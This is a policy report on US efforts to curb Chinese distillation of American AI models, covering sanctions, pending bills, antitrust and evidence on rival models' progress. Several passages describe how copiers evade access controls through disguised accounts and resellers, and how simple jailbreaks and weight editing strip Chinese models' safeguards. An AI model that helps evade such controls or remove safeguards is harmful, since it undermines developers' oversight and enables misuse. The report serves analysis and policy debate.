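It is less clear that adding a company to the Entity List would stop it from copying models. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic says Zhipu was copying Claude on a large scale eighteen months later. A listing doesn't clearly cover API requests, and a company that uses disguised accounts isn't asking for permission anyway. Listing DeepSeek or Moonshot would make it harder for them to buy American chips legally, but would do little to stop them from collecting models' answers.

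IEEPA sanctions are stronger because they can cover services, including answers from a model. CNAS wants the president to first target the resellers and bar American companies from serving the accused developers, and to impose full sanctions only if the copying continues. Just Security would first add the developers to the Entity List. Both would escalate gradually to give the companies a reason to stop.

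Full sanctions would also hurt Americans. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a congressional investigation found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models for customer support and that Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. Sanctions could leave such firms unsure whether they may keep using these models. Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process. These risks may explain why the US government has threatened more action than it has taken, though it hasn't given its reasons.

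### Bills in Congress

Five bills bear on distillation or remote access. None appears to require developers to check their customers' identity.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Huizenga and Moolenaar, Republicans | Identify copiers and account sellers, consider them for the Entity List, and allow sanctions | Approved by a House committee in April |
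| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Hagerty and Scott, Republicans; Kim and Cortez Masto, Democrats | Publish a list of copiers and impose export controls and sanctions on them | With the Senate Banking Committee since August |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Banks and Latta, Republicans; Schiff and Whitesides, Democrats | Let companies share more information about AI security threats | Introduced in July |
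| AI Cyber Defense Act | Harrigan, Republican; Whitesides, Democrat | Develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks | Announced in October |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Lawler, Republican | Let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled items | Passed by the House |

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* has gone furthest of the bills aimed directly at copying models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, 2026). The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Extraction counts as an attack if the copier gets around identity or location checks, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid this kind of training.

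This definition would let the government penalize violations of a company's terms of use. If Anthropic banned a use of Claude's answers that it now allows, a foreign company that continued that use could be put on a government list. The text also sets no minimum scale. It is aimed at China and Russia, but it counts any foreign person who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern". Read literally, that includes a Dutch doctoral student who violates Anthropic's terms by training a small model on Claude's answers. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants targeted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. The committee's amendments may have addressed some of these problems.

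Under the bill, the State Department would have 180 days to determine who has carried out attacks, and would publish a list. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to get around developers' location rules, but not services that merely help people in restricted countries reach the internet to express themselves freely.

An interagency committee would have to vote on adding model copiers to the Entity List, but the original text limits that vote to attacks after the first assessment. DeepSeek and Moonshot would therefore face a vote only if they kept copying. The president could impose sanctions for earlier attacks but would not have to.

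The BLADE Act seems stricter. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Treasury departments would be responsible for imposing export controls and sanctions on everyone listed. Just Security favors giving the president discretion, because a president who can withhold a sanction has something to offer in negotiations. But people who remember earlier responses to Chinese intellectual property theft point out that a president could also withhold sanctions indefinitely.

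The AI Cyber Defense Act would first require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, fears that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind American companies, copying them for 5 to 10 percent of what they spend, and saving its money to overtake them later. He gave no source for that percentage.

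CNAS says the Remote Access Security Act would cover API responses as well as rented computing power. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the bill as covering remote access to equipment, which fits rented chips better than API responses. If this narrower reading is right, passing the bill wouldn't settle whether answering an API request is an export.

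All five bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Sponsors had hoped to use the annual defence bill, and Huizenga offered his text in June as an amendment to a larger package. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, which mentions no distillation bill among them. If the bills lapse, their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The idea could still win support there, since Democrats have co-sponsored three of the five bills and the committee vote was unanimous.

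### Antitrust

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to be careful about what they share and even more careful about what they agree to do with it.

Sharing technical warnings is the safer form of cooperation under antitrust law. Courts normally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against its harm to competition, and Just Security expects narrow sharing about account networks to pass that test. But lawyers have to assess each exchange, which slows down a response that needs to take hours. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission removed a similar doubt about cybersecurity by stating that properly designed sharing shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. CNAS says distillation doesn't fit neatly into that framework, because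 copiers abuse a commercial service instead of breaking into a network.

The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote Just Security's analysis, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. CNAS suggests that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts, which are short codes computed from the text, so that they could spot matches without seeing each other's customers' requests. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word of the prompt changes, so the companies would need a type that gives similar codes to similar prompts.

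Agreeing to exclude the same firm is riskier than sharing information about it. If Anthropic passes on a network address and OpenAI investigates and closes an account, each has made its own decision, but if they agree that neither will serve Moonshot, they have organised a boycott of a competitor. American courts can be harsh on boycotts by companies that together control something a rival needs. The companies could defend the agreement on security grounds, but a judge would notice that it also protects their sales. The same risk applies if they jointly adopt Anthropic's ownership rule, which excludes even firms that have copied nothing. A law requiring the exclusion would largely remove this risk, which is one reason a company might prefer regulation to an industry agreement.

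### Responses abroad

China's government has defended distillation in private as well as in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July, its officials told the Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. This position is softer than the flat rejection of the September advisory, and it leaves Beijing free to decide what counts as theft.

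Opinion in China varies. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote in April that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes as an admission of dependence. The companies have said little about the accusations, apart from Moonshot's denial over Kimi K3.

Less is known about how other governments have reacted, including those whose citizens lost Fable in June. They have few legal ways to object. A developer that refuses service is a private company choosing its customers, and trade agreements generally let governments restrict exports for national security. American officials have mostly approached allies as partners in enforcement, and H.R. 8283 would require a strategy for working with them. Canadian or Japanese officials might reasonably ask why their countries should help enforce limits on access that Washington can withdraw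 from their own citizens without notice.

### Should the law require customer checks?

The best argument for mandatory checks is that someone copying a model needs only one careless supplier, as the reported move from Claude to Astra suggests. Strict developers also lose customers to laxer rivals, as Anthropic expected to under its ownership rule. A legal minimum for all developers would solve both problems.

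The argument is even stronger for aggregators, which hold customer records that developers lack. CNAS notes that they earn money by passing on as many requests as possible, so self-interest won't make them share those records.

If Parliament or Congress made identity checks compulsory, it could also protect customers by requiring developers to explain refusals and offer an appeal to a human. The same law could limit how long anyone may keep a passport image.

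The main argument against a mandate is that the checks may not stop the people they are meant for. Suppose that every account required a real person's identity document, and that recruiting each person cost $50. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $1.2 million. That would add noticeably to the few million dollars that the answers from those accounts were probably worth, but not enough to deter a well-funded developer. Everyone else would also have to hand over documents, and a few vendors such as Persona would hold more of them.

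A legal standard would also be slow to change. CNAS warns that slow policy leaves "predictable windows" that adversaries can study, and copiers could read a fixed list of required checks to learn what they had to get past. Start-ups would find the cost of these checks harder to absorb than OpenAI would. Anyone could still download an open-weight model without showing identification.

People who want tough government action generally haven't asked for compulsory checks, preferring to penalize copiers rather than make access harder for everyone. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to list the Chinese companies, to buy time for safer development. CNAS wants sanctions on copiers but only voluntary best practices for verifying business customers.

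The June order can be cited both for and against stricter nationality checks. Better checks would have spared Anthropic's American customers from losing access, but they would also have made it easy to cut off every foreigner, and the government could use them again whenever it liked. Anthropic complained at the time that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

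A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Congress could require American aggregators and cloud platforms to identify customers who buy very large volumes of answers, keep the records, and disclose them when a developer shows evidence of copying. The rule would not affect a student who makes a few thousand requests. It also would not bind transfer stations in Hong Kong, which would have to be pursued through sanctions or foreign police. But it would cover the intermediaries within reach of American law, which now have the least incentive to investigate their customers.

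## What the restrictions have done to rival models

Laws against copying, like the controls developers already run, are justified only if copying helps the companies that do it. If it does, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others would be further behind American developers today had nobody got past the controls, but no one has measured how much further.

Even perfect controls, which would end the fake accounts and the transfer stations, would not stop a Chinese developer from training on conversations with Claude that people post online, on the answers of its own largest model, or on another Chinese company's open-weight model. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired a skill from an American model, the others can freely distil it from that developer.

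Outsiders can't run the direct test, which is to train one Chinese model with and without the copied data. CNAS says such training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and that Epoch AI projects more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might also go out of date quickly, because copying methods keep changing. The accused companies could get closest to an answer, but they have little reason to publish one. Developers often leave a dataset out of a small training run to see what it contributes.

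### Copying or engineering

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused firms' work. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies also say copying has narrowed the performance gap and cut research and computing costs. But the scale of a campaign is evidence only of how much a company hoped to gain from it.

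The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They are right that the figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek said it covered only the final training run of its V3 model and excluded earlier research. But that doesn't show how much of the missing cost was for copied data.

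CNAS argues more convincingly that copied answers may replace expert-written training data, which Chinese developers can't easily buy at home because China has few companies like Scale AI. CNAS also cites a former ByteDance engineer, Zhang Chi, who appeared to confirm in an interview that unauthorised distillation is widespread. His remark is evidence that companies do it, but not of how much it helps.

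In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions and customer checks to curb copying, but they describe how much capability it transfers as "unclear and disputed". They explain that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and don't always improve the resulting model. They also credit Chinese companies with advances of their own.

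Z.ai (Zhipu) says it produced GLM-5.3 by keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and adding computing power, tasks and practice environments to the post-training, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Z.ai reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The agencies say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026. Both accounts could be true, since copied answers and grades are most useful in post-training.

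Computing power is another possible explanation. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot also had access to restricted Nvidia chips. If the officials are right, some of the progress that the government attributes to copying came from hardware.

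### How far behind Chinese models are

Several groups have estimated how many months the best Chinese models lag behind American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an estimate in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI estimate. For GLM-5.3, Barry gives an estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports one from CAISI's parent agency.

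| Model | Skill | Months behind | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 | CAISI, via Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 | NIST, via The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |

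AISI previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from these tests.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, has the best overall figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts K3 at 158 points on the index and Claude Fable 5 at 163. The leading American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, K3's five-point gap equals about four months of progress.

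The same index can be used to roughly test the agencies' claim. SCSP puts the Chinese deficit at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the copying campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came earlier. Copying could have begun before anyone noticed it, and one strong release can move the index a lot. Still, the gap widened in the first year of large-scale copying, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that copying drives all of the Chinese labs' progress. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

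Chinese models may also be further behind than their public benchmark scores suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3 and GPT-5.5 at 81.0. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. PortBench is CAISI's private test, so developers can't train on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the benchmarks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

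K3's results are also uneven. People comparing models' website and app designs preferred its work to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, but it scored only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models came close to 90. This pattern could be a sign of copying, since some skills are easier to extract than others, but CNAS notes that a company with limited computing power would produce a similar pattern if it concentrated on commercially useful skills.

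### What distillation adds in experiments

Controlled experiments show that distillation can help a lot, at least with small models. In one of the most useful, published in its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 percent after training on examples generated mostly by R1, close to R1's own 79.8 percent.

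In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned to imitate its style and had improved little on tasks that the copied data didn't cover. Copiers now have better material, such as reasoning traces. CNAS also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved models on specific benchmarks.

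None of these experiments measures how much a Chinese developer would lose under perfect controls. DeepSeek's student model learned from DeepSeek's own larger model, so no American company could have blocked it. A developer that already has a strong teacher model gains from Claude only to the extent that Claude is better. For most skills, that gain is probably much smaller than the 25 points in DeepSeek's experiment, though it could be large for the few in which Chinese models are far behind.

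Cybersecurity is the closest thing to a real-world test of strict controls, because American developers block more requests there than in most other fields. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested K3 in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block those requests.

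This explanation fits Z.ai's models less well. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released six months earlier, but comparable in cyber skills to one released four months earlier. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, which came out a month after K3, scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model. If blocked answers were a serious obstacle, Z.ai should have been further behind in cyber skills than in other areas, but it wasn't.

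The test is imperfect because the blocks covered only some models, and Z.ai reportedly turned to other models after giving up on Fable. GLM-5.3 also does much worse in some evaluations than in Anthropic's. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

### Whether more copying makes a stronger model

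The Chinese companies that copied most do not seem to have the best models, which is some evidence that distillation is not the main source of Chinese progress. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. Yet CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, and it had said much the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It has not ranked a MiniMax model first in any of these assessments.

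The September figures don't show a clear relationship either. Anthropic attributed 44 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Z.ai, though over a longer period, and Z.ai made the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity.

This is decent evidence against a simple link between how much a company copies and how strong its models are, but weaker evidence that copying doesn't help. Anthropic's counts leave out copying from other developers, and some exchanges are more useful than others. DeepSeek, for example, used some of its small share to have Claude grade answers. Companies that are behind may also copy more because they are behind. MiniMax's models might be even weaker without Claude, and public scores can't rule that out.

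### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Chinese models have consistently shown weaker safeguards than American ones in tests. In a CAISI test that Just Security describes, a DeepSeek model never refused a hacking or scam request, while comparable American models almost always did. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor, but Irregular's result supports the same conclusion about GLM-5.3.

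GLM-5.2 is a partial exception. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where the requests showed no sign of bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models.

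Differences of this size between accused companies suggest that each developer's own safety training matters a great deal. The agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of large-scale copying, so copying alone can't explain why one refused and the other didn't. Just Security says research suggests that distillation can erode safety training, but gives no figures. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare a distilled model with an otherwise identical model that wasn't distilled, and tests of finished products don't make that comparison.

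Part of the difference between Chinese and American models also comes from how they are released, not from copying. American developers run classifiers alongside their models, and CAISI left these on for its safeguard tests. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 gets only the model, as CAISI did when it ran the test on its own servers. Users can remove the remaining refusals by altering the model's parameters. A Chinese model trained without American data and given excellent safety training would still have this weakness once its developer released it as open-weight.

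### Customers who turn to Chinese models

Restrictions may also help rivals by sending them customers. The best evidence of growing demand is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which described a rapid rise in global use of Chinese models in 2025. Just Security reports that their spread among American companies is displacing American open-source developers.

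American companies that choose rival models probably do so because of price. Restrictions don't explain the choice, since these companies can buy Claude and GPT freely. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Control also matters, because a provider can't change or withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 for its speed weeks after its release, some of them on their own organisations' computers.

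Customers that American developers turn away have a stronger reason to switch to rival models, though nobody has published a count of those who did. The revenue could matter to a small rival. Suppose Anthropic's ownership rule turned away $200 million of business a year, in line with its own estimate of "low hundreds of millions", and that a third of those customers moved to Z.ai and paid 40 percent of Claude's price. Z.ai would gain about $27 million a year, a quarter of the $105 million CAISI says Z.ai earned in 2025. This calculation is illustrative, and many of those customers might have chosen a Chinese model anyway.

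The June suspension of Fable may have given companies in allied countries a similar reason to look for other providers. Moonshot released K3 two weeks after Fable came back, and planned to make it open-weight. K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). No figures show whether foreign companies switched as a result.

### Less access for independent researchers

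Hidden reasoning traces, mistaken blocks and regional limits also restrict what researchers outside the companies can do with American models. They can do some of this work on open-weight models instead. AISI says some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, needs access to a model's parameters. Restrictions on American models therefore encourage researchers to study Chinese ones, whose safeguards and training may differ from those of the models most people use.

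The restrictions also make the capability gap harder to check. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on American models to measure their full cyber skills. A university team that tested the public versions would see more refusals, which would make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. Government institutes and developers can avoid this mistake, but outside researchers generally can't unless a developer approves them for a less restricted model.
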